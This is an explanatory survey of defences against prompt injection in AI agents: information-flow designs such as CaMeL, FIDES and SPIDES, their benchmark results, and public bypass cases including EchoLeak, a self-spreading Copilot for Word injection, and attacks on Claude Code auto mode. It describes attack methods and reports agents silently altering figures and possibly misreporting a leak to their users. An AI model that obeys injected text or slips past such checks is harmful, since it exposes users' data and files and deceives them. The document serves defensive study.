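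That may leave the agent with a small job compared with a human assistant, whom most employers would expect to handle both shopping and email. Willison quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, who advised users of the Atlas browser that it is generally safer to ask the agent to add ingredients to a shopping cart than to tell it to "review my emails and take whatever actions are needed".

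## Tests of agents whose permissions are enforced outside the model

An agent with a narrow task is easier to secure, but most people want an assistant that can read their email and act on it. Kurakin and colleagues found that even the most resistant models can be hijacked, so researchers have designed agents that can do some of this work safely even when this happens. In these designs, ordinary program code decides which of the model's proposed actions go ahead.

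### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but it never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, so an injection that hijacks it can't make it send or delete anything. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them.

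Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores the text as, say, $VAR1 and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1, which the quarantined model writes and the controller stores as $VAR2. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to show $VAR2 to the user. If the email contains an order to delete the user's mail, only the quarantined model reads it. The privileged model can see the quarantined model's answer directly only when software can check that it belongs to a fixed set, such as "urgent" or "not urgent".

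Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection. The user also reads the quarantined model's output, so an attacker who hijacks a summary could use it to persuade them to paste private data into the attacker's website.

### A document, an address and two manipulations

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out another flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, and presented a system called CaMeL that fixes it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the flaw using their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. The privileged model can plan this without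 seeing the notes:

1. Find the notes.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the document's name and Bob's address.
3. Fetch the document with that name.
4. Send it to that address.

The two-model pattern stops an attacker who plants an order in the notes to forward the user's whole inbox, because the plan has no step that forwards the inbox and nothing in the notes can add one. It doesn't stop planted text that makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address in place of Bob's. The controller would then carry out the four steps as planned and send the document to the attacker.

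CaMeL's privileged model writes the plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. The address is therefore labelled as coming from the notes. Before the program sends anything, the interpreter checks the values and their labels against a policy, such as one that allows email only to trusted recipients. The document is sent if the user already trusts the extracted address, and the software can ask the user if the address is unknown.

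An attacker could also change the document's name instead of the address, so that Bob receives a salary file. A rule that documents may go only to people allowed to read them would stop this, but a rule about trusted recipients wouldn't. If Bob is allowed to read both files, he may still get the wrong one.

The policy can't distinguish Bob's new address from the attacker's if both are unknown. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian described this kind of ambiguity, which takes new information to resolve. The user may have it, which is a good reason to ask.

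CaMeL guarantees that injected text can't add an action to the plan or send data where the policy forbids. The guarantee depends on correct labels, a sensible policy, an interpreter without serious bugs and a request that really came from the user. If the user pastes a stranger's text into the request, the privileged model will treat it as the user's own. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that prompt injection was still not solved, mainly because users would have to write and maintain policies and might tire of approving actions.

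### Tracking what influenced each action

CaMeL's planner has to write the whole program before it sees any results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the planner choose one action at a time. FIDES uses information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s that labels data and carries the labels over to anything derived from it.

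Each label has two parts. Integrity records whether the data is trusted, and a result is untrusted if any of its sources was. Confidentiality records who may read the data, and a result may be read only by people who could read all of its sources. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example. Alex asks an agent to deal with some unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't yet allowed to know them, has written to Alex too. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are

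{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the software won't let it reply to Marco without asking Alex. No attacker is involved here. The same rule that blocks theft also catches an agent's careless mistakes.

FIDES checks two main policies. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if nothing untrusted has influenced the decision. Data may go only to people allowed to read it. A developer can combine these policies, or apply them differently to different parts of an action. For example, the recipient of a message might have to come from a trusted source, while its text may quote a web page.

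If the planner read a stranger's email directly, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore replaces such text with variables, much as the two-model pattern does, but hides only the parts that would change the planner's label. The planner can pass a variable along unread, have a quarantined model process it, or reveal its contents, which tightens the restrictions on the planner's later actions.

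Some tasks depend on what the text says. When a user asks an agent to add a meeting to the calendar if anyone has requested one, the planner has to check whether anyone has. FIDES can limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, then have that model fill in the date and participants without showing them to the planner. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, too little to contain an instruction, so a policy may let it influence an action. But ten such answers have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, and an attacker who controls the text can choose among them.

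FIDES enforces explicit secrecy, meaning that private data can't flow directly into places where an attacker can read it. This doesn't stop an attacker from inferring something about the data from the agent's behaviour. If an agent emails a supplier to delay an order only when the firm's bank balance is low, the supplier learns something about the balance even if the email never mentions it. Costa and colleagues could have prevented this, but only by forbidding most useful actions once an agent had read anything private.

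### Who writes the policies

A policy with too many trusted recipients lets data out, and one with too few makes the assistant useless. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, wrote that even he had trouble thinking through such policies. Besides writing or choosing a policy for each tool, a developer who connects a new service to Microsoft's experimental labelling software has to describe the tool's output and write code that carries labels from its inputs to its outputs.

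Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, tried having a language model write a new policy for each request. Their system, Conseca, gives the model the user's request and context that the developer trusts, such as the user's contacts and file names, but not the contents of emails. The model returns a set of rules with a reason for each, and ordinary code checks every action the agent proposes against them. This applies least privilege to each request without anyone having to work out in advance what the agent will need.

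In one example, Alice asks an agent to reply to any urgent work emails. The generated policy lets the agent send mail only from Alice, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and it forbids the agent to delete anything. This is much stricter than giving the agent full use of her mailbox, but a hijacked agent could still send private information to any colleague by putting "urgent" in the subject line.

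Conseca enforces its rules with code that can't be persuaded to ignore them, but the model that writes those rules can make mistakes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Conseca's guarantees assume this model is safe, and that a hijacked planner can look for harmful actions the policy happens to allow. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that a policy is only as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants. They suggest that users could approve each policy before the agent starts, and that experts could audit the reasons later. This would catch some mistakes, but users who don't read short warnings are unlikely to read a list of rules.

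### Tasks lost and attacks stopped

The table gives results for the three systems. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) collected the CaMeL figures in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. The FIDES figures are averages for GPT-4o over AgentDojo's four simulated environments.

| System and test | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Attacks that still worked | Running cost |
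|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | 84% | 77% | None of the kinds it was designed to stop | About 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output |
| FIDES, AgentDojo | 84% | 50% | None, against 152 with no defence | Extra model calls, with no overall figure |
| Conseca, 20 office tasks | 70% | 60% | One planted email, only when the user had asked the agent to do what urgent emails requested | No figure |

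These results can't be used to rank the systems. The tests used different models, and CaMeL faced attacks while it worked on the tasks, whereas the FIDES completion rates come from runs without attacks. Conseca's security test used a single planted email with an instruction to forward messages about security problems to an employee. The unprotected agent forwarded them even when the user had asked it only to sort the mail.

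Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same policies. The basic agent completed about 42%. FIDES's completion rate was about 34 percentage points lower than that of an agent with no protection. The drop was largest in banking, from 98.8% to 52.5%, and in the workplace chat environment, from 93.3% to 47.6%.

In those two environments, more than 40% of the tasks depended on the contents of untrusted data. Many of the banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and do what it said. FIDES blocked these by design, because it exists to prevent agents from following instructions in untrusted text. Completing them would require a looser policy, however capable the planner. Some other tasks failed because GPT-4o often mixed up variables or revealed text it didn't need to see, and a more capable planner can complete those. When Costa and colleagues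 replaced GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

Even with the policy checks switched off, hiding untrusted text from the planner cut the number of successful injections from 152 to 21. Those 21 worked because the planner could still reveal an attacker's text and then act on it freely. Switching the checks on stopped them. A simpler version that could never reveal hidden text stopped every attack without any checks, but completed only 38% to 57% of tasks, depending on the environment.

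The zero in the FIDES row is less impressive than it looks, because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. Their labels therefore covered every place an attack in the test could come from. A company that deploys FIDES has to decide which data to distrust before it knows where the attacks will be.

Narisetty and colleagues complain more broadly that researchers have tested most systems of this type only against static attacks, which made many filters look better than they were. They tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. On a small open-weight model, Progent cut the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written with knowledge of the defence did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They call this one small data point because they used a single hand-written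 attack template on a weak model.

Adaptive attacks should matter less for these systems than for filters, because rewording an email doesn't change the label that marks it as coming from a stranger. A determined attacker would look instead for data that someone forgot to label, a policy that allows too much or a bug in the software that enforces it. Testing reworded versions of AgentDojo's attacks would reveal few of these weaknesses.

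### Agents built for narrower jobs

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that any general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable security guarantees. They suggest deliberately limiting what agents can do. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that follow this rule to different degrees.

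| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Text in the results can do nothing to the model |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | Change the content of a planned action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get its own document wrongly classified |
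| Two models | A quarantined model reads the text and a privileged model acts | Change the values that the quarantined model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL, and software runs it | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Distort the first step, before the message is removed |

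The last pattern defends against attacks by users. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and includes an instruction to give a huge discount. The software has the model turn the request into a database search, then deletes the customer's message before the model writes a reply from the search results.

In the map-reduce example, a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file sent to accounts by disguising it as an invoice, but could have achieved the same by sending a real invoice. The injection therefore gains the attacker nothing, which is close to how Dongol defined security.

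Beurer-Kellner and colleagues present designs for ten applications, from a customer service chatbot to a software engineering agent, but these are only designs, without measured results. The most secure pattern, the action selector, is also the most limited. It can send a customer a link to their last order, but it can't read the order and answer a question about it.

### Agents that have to look at a screen

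These designs suit tools with a clear purpose, such as "send email". A computer-use agent looks at screenshots and clicks, and the same click can log in, delete a file or open a hostile website, depending on what is under the pointer. The agent also normally looks at the screen before each step, so it can't easily keep its planner away from untrusted content.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planner prepare for many possible screens. A second model looks at the screen and answers questions such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and the answer selects one of the branches already in the plan. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

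On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of a leading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, when a task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, it completed only 28% of the same tasks. Foerster and colleagues limited the unprotected agent to 15 steps per task to save time and money. With that limit, it completed 37.7% of the benchmark, well below its published score of 58.1%.

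The adapted CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the agent without protection. Foerster and colleagues adapted FIDES in the same way, and it completed a similar share of tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens, because its planner rereads the whole history at every step. Choosing one action at a time makes an agent more flexible, but it can use a very large number of tokens on long tasks.

The fixed plan stopped attackers from adding actions, but they could still influence which branch the agent took. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan had a branch for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site without departing from the plan.

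Attacks got past two additional checks, one that compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code and another that asked a different model for a second opinion. CaMeL's and FIDES's policies weren't included, because a policy for "click" is of little use unless something can work out what the click will do.

### Labels on web pages

A browser agent has a similar difficulty because a shop's page may contain the buttons the agent needs, a stranger's review and the user's saved card number. *Prismata* (2026) points out that a defence has to separate the page's structure from its untrusted content, and that this content can manipulate whatever does the separating.

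*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having website owners label their own pages. An owner marks reviews as untrusted and card details as private, and lists the sites that may receive the private data. The user keeps a list of sites whose owners they trust, and SPIDES treats everything from any other site as untrusted. As in FIDES, variables hide untrusted and private text from the planner until it requests their contents.

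SPIDES can't determine what a given click will do, so it treats every click as potentially harmful. On a trusted site, where the user may be logged in, it allows a click only if nothing untrusted has influenced the agent. On other sites, it assumes the user has no account, so the main danger is leaking data. The agent may act on those sites if nothing untrusted has influenced it, or if the site is allowed to receive every piece of data involved. Anything else needs the user's approval, except running arbitrary code in the browser, which SPIDES always blocks.

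The researchers tested it on 28 linked websites that they had built and labelled themselves, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. Whenever a model read the attacker's text, the test let the attacker dictate the model's next output, so the researchers didn't have to search for effective injections. This worst case largely answers the complaint about static attacks, since no injection could control the model more completely.

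Across five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, none of the attacks succeeded against SPIDES, and it completed 67% to 86% of the tasks. SOPGuard, a defence that asks for approval when data moves between sites, failed against 53% to 73% of attacks, partly because it doesn't cover attacks that stay within one site. An agent that could see everything completed more tasks than SPIDES with three of the models, but SPIDES completed the most with the other two. One reason was that the model providers' safety filters sometimes refused to process passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES avoided some of these refusals by hiding this material from the main model.

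The test also shows that even a very short answer can mislead an agent. A defence called UCM hides strangers' text from the planner but lets the quarantined model pass it numbers and multiple-choice answers. Between 5% and 7% of attacks on UCM succeeded, by supplying false data rather than planting instructions. SPIDES treats even a short answer as untrusted once the planner has seen it. When Zverev and colleagues changed UCM to keep all such answers hidden, it stopped every attack, as SPIDES did, but completed fewer tasks.

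These guarantees depend on the labels. If a site owner forgets to mark reviews as untrusted, SPIDES treats them as trusted by default. If the user leaves their bank off the list of trusted sites, SPIDES treats the account details as public. It also can't always tell recipients on the same site apart, so a message might go to the wrong person. Zverev and colleagues compare the labels to the descriptions that many sites already provide for blind users, and expect the extra work to be modest. But labels mainly protect customers who use agents, so a shop has little reason to add them until many of its customers do.

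### The first products and the user's approval

Microsoft has begun to put FIDES into software that other companies can use. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that the company's toolkit for building agents now included FIDES as an experimental feature. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub have also added experimental support for FIDES to the command-line version of GitHub's coding agent, but it covers only some of the agent's tools.

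GitHub's labels mark everything from a public project as public and untrusted, and everything from a private project as private and trusted. Suppose a stranger posts a bug report on a public project asking the agent to copy files from a private one into a public reply. The agent may be fooled and read the private files. But once it has read both untrusted and private material, the policy stops it from posting in public, so it never completes the lethal trifecta. This labelling is wrong when a private project contains untrusted text, such as a customer's message pasted in by an employee.

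The toolkit's default is riskier because it treats output from unlabelled tools as trusted and public. If a developer forgets a label, the protection is lost without an error. Microsoft is asking developers whether the toolkit should distrust unlabelled tools instead. That would be safer, but it would interrupt users more often until developers had labelled all their tools.

When an action breaks a policy, the toolkit can either block it or ask the user. In tests by Zverev and colleagues, SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals for each task it completed, and they assumed an ideal user who always recognised an unsafe request. Real users are much less reliable. Willison describes a study published by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a session of permission requests, one of which the researchers had replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it.

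If users of these systems were equally careless, about 86% of the attacks that reached an approval request would succeed. Users might catch more attacks if they received fewer, more specific requests, as Microsoft and OpenAI recommend. A developer who doesn't want to rely on the user can have the software block the action, as Costa and colleagues did in their AgentDojo tests, but then the agent also fails at every legitimate task that requires that action.

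## What has happened in deployed products

Anyone can attack an agent once a company releases it to the public. The main evidence about deployed agents comes from public reports in which a company adds a safeguard, a researcher gets past it and the company responds. Some responses changed what the software allows, while others only made the model less likely to follow injected instructions.

### Microsoft's Copilot assistants

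Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in Copilot that Aim had named EchoLeak. A stranger could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot might read the email and leak private data to the stranger, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft already filtered for injections and restricted links and images, but each defence had a gap, and a single email could get through all of them. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before Aim published the attack that June, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

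Johann Rehberger found another chain of flaws in the business and consumer versions of Copilot, which he describes in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. One part of the attack persisted between sessions. He reported the flaws in 2025 and Microsoft has since patched them.

A third case has been much harder to repair. On 6 March 2026 the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy told Microsoft that instructions hidden in a Word document could spread through Copilot for Word. In his demonstration, a user drafted a report with the document as source material. Copilot halved the report's financial figures and copied the hidden instructions into it, so the report could infect any document drafted from it. Copilot didn't tell the user about either change, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*.

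iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes what followed. In early April Microsoft released a new version of Copilot's editing feature, which resisted Måløy's original wording. He reworded the instructions and they worked again. On 14 July Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5, and by the next day Måløy had got past that too. He published his findings after 144 days, instead of the usual 90, but kept the exact wording to himself. Willison noted that there was still no fix for the whole class of attack.

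Måløy's explanation is that a model has to read a text to judge whether it is safe, and by then the text has already influenced it. A separate detector would need to be about as capable as the model it protects. This is a good argument against relying on detection, and most other safeguards don't suit this task either. A permission check can stop Copilot from emailing a report to a stranger, but Copilot needs permission to write figures in a report, and the check can't detect wrong figures. Labels like those in FIDES might help more, because a label showing that part of the new report came from an untrusted document would at least give the next user some warning.

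Måløy found two other Copilot flaws in 2026. One let a web page plant an unwanted memory in the assistant, and Microsoft fixed it for every customer at once. The other let outside emails distort Copilot's summaries in Outlook and insert internal material into replies. The fix for this second flaw works only if the customer has turned on a setting that marks external senders, so some companies may still be exposed without knowing it.

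### A rule about web addresses

The loophole that Ayush Paul found in Claude's chat assistant became public in July 2026. Anthropic's rule let Claude visit only addresses the user had typed or its search tool had returned. Willison (2026) had admired this design because it blocks invented addresses however persuasive the injection is.

But the rule had an exception for links on pages that Claude had already fetched, so a hostile site could learn about the user by seeing which of its links Claude followed. Anthropic removed the exception. It paid Paul no bounty, saying it had already found the problem itself.

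Unlike Microsoft's changes to Copilot for Word, this change closed the whole route. But it also stops Claude from following a useful link on a page it has fetched, unless the user pastes in the address or the search tool finds it.

### Why Anthropic stopped asking for permission

Claude Code used to ask its user before it ran most commands or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains that users had grown tired of these questions and stopped paying close attention. They could run the agent in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections it can reach, but sandboxes took work to maintain. Or they could turn the questions off, which was unsafe in most situations. Anthropic meant auto mode as a compromise, in which a second model (the classifier) does the checking.

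By August, when Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on most plans, users were approving 97% of permission requests. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for review, so they were not approving everything by reflex. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% of whom refused a planted dangerous command, auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals also show how far the two checks overlapped:

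| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, instead of six. So the commands that fooled the classifier also tended to fool people, and a tired human reviewer would be a poor second layer.

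Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users choose their own mode and may choose differently for risky work, and because a model did the grading. But both comparisons favour auto mode, and it's fairly clear that it is safer than relying on a user who clicks "approve" all day.

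### No successes in 720 attempts

That result concerns dangerous commands in general. The 720 failed injection attempts come from a separate test that Anthropic commissioned from a company called Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode.

If every attempt were independent, this result would rule out a success rate above about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But each of the 72 scenarios was run ten times, and repeated runs of one scenario don't test different attacks. If each scenario is counted once, the same calculation rules out only rates above about 4%, and that limit applies only to attacks similar to those tested. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not revise them for the newer models or for auto mode. Nasr and colleagues had shown that a defence can look much better when attackers don't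 adapt to it.

The test also provides little evidence about auto mode itself, because almost all the resistance came from the models. With auto mode's checks switched off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about two in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. A second check could make more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Trajectory Labs tested in OpenAI's own coding agent. Attacks on it succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. OpenAI had released a new version of that reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

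Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier more directly by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. On the unseen attacks, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is a small example of testing and repair working as intended.

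### Three attacks on auto mode

The first public bypass came on 12 August, two days before auto mode became the default. *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) reported that the agent ran untrusted code from the internet in 6 of 10 trials, with the classifier's approval.

Two weeks later, Rehberger published *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026), in which he asked the agent to summarise a website he controlled. The agent correctly refused to run a program that the site supplied, but then wrote its own code, which ran hostile code from the same download. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the main version of the attack worked in three of five runs, and two variants worked in three and four of five. The widely quoted 80% is therefore the best of three results from five runs each. Across all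 three versions, the attack worked in 10 of 15 runs, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 38% to 88%. Rehberger stressed how small the sample was, but even the bottom of that range is a serious problem for someone who leaves the agent unattended.

Cornelißen (2026), in *0,00 Prozent im Test, 80 Prozent im Angriff*, explains why the classifier approved the commands. It receives the commands that the agent is about to run but not their output, so hostile text on a web page can't easily manipulate it. But it also never received the file that made Rehberger's attack work, and each command looked harmless by itself.

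In a few runs, Claude detected that something was wrong and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked the command. A classifier without information about the agent's reasons can treat stopping a running program as destructive, so here one layer of defence prevented another from limiting the damage.

AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports a third attack, on developers who use an agent to check someone else's software for security problems. Instructions scattered through the software's source code could make the agent run hostile code. The attack worked on Claude Code in auto mode and on OpenAI's Codex with its automatic reviewer. The models it worked on included Claude Sonnet 5, one of the three with a perfect record in the Trajectory Labs test. Earlier in August, Willison had doubted that any version of auto mode could catch a hostile package that looked like part of the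 job, and this attack is close to that case.

### Was Rehberger's attack prompt injection?

Rehberger presents his attack as indirect prompt injection. He argues that an attacker doesn't have to tell the model what to do, but can make the dangerous route look like the best way to finish the user's task. Several programmers disagreed. In Recursing's discussion thread about the post, one called the attack a trojan (a harmful program disguised as something useful) tailored to Claude's habits. Another thought it would work just as well with manual approval, or on a human programmer who opened the same download. Willison (2026) accepted a similar objection and suggested the name "confused environment attack".

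The critics are right under the usual definition of prompt injection, since Rehberger's website gave the model no instructions. But veganmosfet and the AI Now Institute both describe their own attacks as prompt injection, so there is a case against taking "0%" literally even without Rehberger's example.

The distinction affects which defences work, although the victim loses the same files either way. Training a model to ignore planted instructions can't stop an attack that contains no such instructions. A sandbox can limit the damage from both kinds of attack, because it restricts what a program can reach regardless of why the agent ran it.

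### Anthropic's reply

Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that Anthropic told Rehberger auto mode was working as designed. According to Crosley, the company closed the report as "Informative" and described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier. It said the real security boundary was operating-system isolation together with control over network connections.

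This position is reasonable, and the August announcement had already warned that auto mode did not eliminate risk. But the position is hard to reconcile with how Anthropic's staff had promoted the feature. According to Rehberger, Boris Cherny of Anthropic had written that layers of defence could reduce the success rate of unseen injections to approximately zero. Rehberger considered these mixed messages. Crosley thinks the reply was honest and that Anthropic should never have marketed the near-zero figure as a property of the product.

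Anthropic tightened auto mode soon afterwards. A release on 1 September stopped it from automatically approving certain attempts to get round network restrictions or obtain cloud credentials. It also made the agent ask permission before first reading a file outside the user's project. The next day's release let companies with unattended agents deny every action that would otherwise need a person's approval. Crosley points out that Anthropic didn't say in the release notes whether any of this would have stopped Rehberger's attack, in which no single action looked wrong.

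Rehberger, Willison and Crosley all recommend a sandbox, and Claude Code has one built in, but sandboxes also fail. The 1 September release also fixed a bug that let the agent reach some websites its user had blocked. Anthropic writes that many of its most surprising security failures have been in containment, the part of its defences that limits what an agent can reach. InfoQ (2026) reports that some of these failures involved connections the rules had allowed, and that Anthropic changed its designs as a result. Fixed limits also go through rounds of bypass and repair, but the defender usually corrects a particular rule or piece of code instead of trying to anticipate every persuasive text.

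### Six thousand emails

In the best-known public success for the defence, Fernando Irarrázaval, a private individual, gave an assistant some secrets and invited anyone on the internet to extract them by email. The assistant ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with Claude Opus 4.6 as its model. Its instructions were never to reveal the secrets, run code or change its own files because of something in an email. Some 2,000 people made about 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. The challenge cost him about $500 in model use, and Google suspended the email account because it was receiving so many emails.

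In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against the slightly older Opus 4.5. At that rate, 6,000 attempts would have produced about 30 successes. The newer model may explain part of the difference, but Irarrázaval's set-up was also much easier to defend. He had one kind of secret to protect and could name it in the instructions, and attackers could reach the assistant only by email. An ordinary user's inbox contains a lot of private material that nobody has listed, and the user wants the assistant to act on some of the emails.

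If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 6,000 would suggest a success rate below 0.05% for attackers like these. But many participants probably tried similar ideas, so the 6,000 emails contained far fewer distinct attacks. The result is still good evidence that casual attackers now struggle to trick a well-instructed assistant that runs on a strong model.

### Evidence of criminal use

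Researchers carried out all of these attacks with permission or on their own accounts, but real attackers have used prompt injection too. In February 2026 someone exploited an injection flaw in Cline, an open-source coding agent, to install OpenClaw on users' computers without asking. According to AInauten's *The AI security nightmare is here and it looks suspiciously like lobster*, the security researcher Adnan Khan had published a demonstration of the flaw only days earlier. OpenClaw is not malicious, but the attacker could presumably have installed software that was. The short time between publication and attack helps explain why Måløy kept his wording private.

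*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are now building tools for indirect prompt injection. This shows interest, but not how many people have lost anything. Microsoft warns of links that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, which can plant a false memory in the assistant as soon as the user clicks. Security teams can find such links by searching emails and web pages, but the links do no harm unless someone clicks them.

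Counts of detected injections are hard to interpret for the same reason. Suppose a security company finds 10,000 web pages with hidden instructions for AI agents. If agents visit a tenth of those pages, follow the instructions on 1% of the pages they visit, and safeguards block half of the resulting actions, five pages have caused harm. Some of the 10,000 may be jokes, advertising or researchers' tests. If the number of pages doubles in a year but agents follow the instructions a third as often, harm falls even though detections rise.

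Detection counts can also be too low. Paul's hostile page appeared only to Claude, so a person or an ordinary scanner visiting the site would not have seen it. One successful theft using such a page could matter more than thousands of crude injections that every agent ignores.

### What reaches the public record

Researchers rarely write about their failed attempts to hijack an assistant, so if a hundred people try and three succeed, the public reads only about the three successes. Irarrázaval's challenge is unusual because he committed to an open test before anyone knew the result. Most failed attacks in everyday use are even less likely to be reported, because few users would notice them. The Daily Claude, an unofficial newsletter, did report one case, in which a well-known website served an injection to Claude Code and Claude Code refused it.

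Successful thefts can also go unreported. A thief has no reason to publish a working attack, and an agent that has leaked a file may tell its user that everything went well. One reader of Rehberger's post was surprised that criminals weren't already using similar attacks, and another replied that perhaps they were and nobody knew. Unreported failed attacks make agents look weaker than they are, while unreported thefts make them look safer, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

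Companies also decide what counts as a vulnerability. Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking. Under Anthropic's bounty rules, if other software then runs one of those files, the user is responsible. Microsoft's response to the Copilot flaws Rehberger found included an entry in the public vulnerability database, whereas Anthropic closed his report on auto mode as informational. A count based on vulnerability databases, such as the one OWASP used for its ranking, would probably include the Copilot flaws and miss the auto mode one, even though both attacks worked.

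Vendors have similar freedom over their own tests. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation with no successful attacks and put the result in a product announcement. To its credit, Anthropic also reported in that announcement that auto mode allowed 11% of dangerous commands and that the miss rate in Apollo's test was 7%. Those figures are more useful to anyone deciding whether to add a sandbox. Companies that run these assistants also hold records of millions of real sessions. If they regularly checked a random sample and published how many sessions contained an injection, how many injections worked and what users lost, outsiders could follow the trend without depending on the attacks researchers choose to publish.
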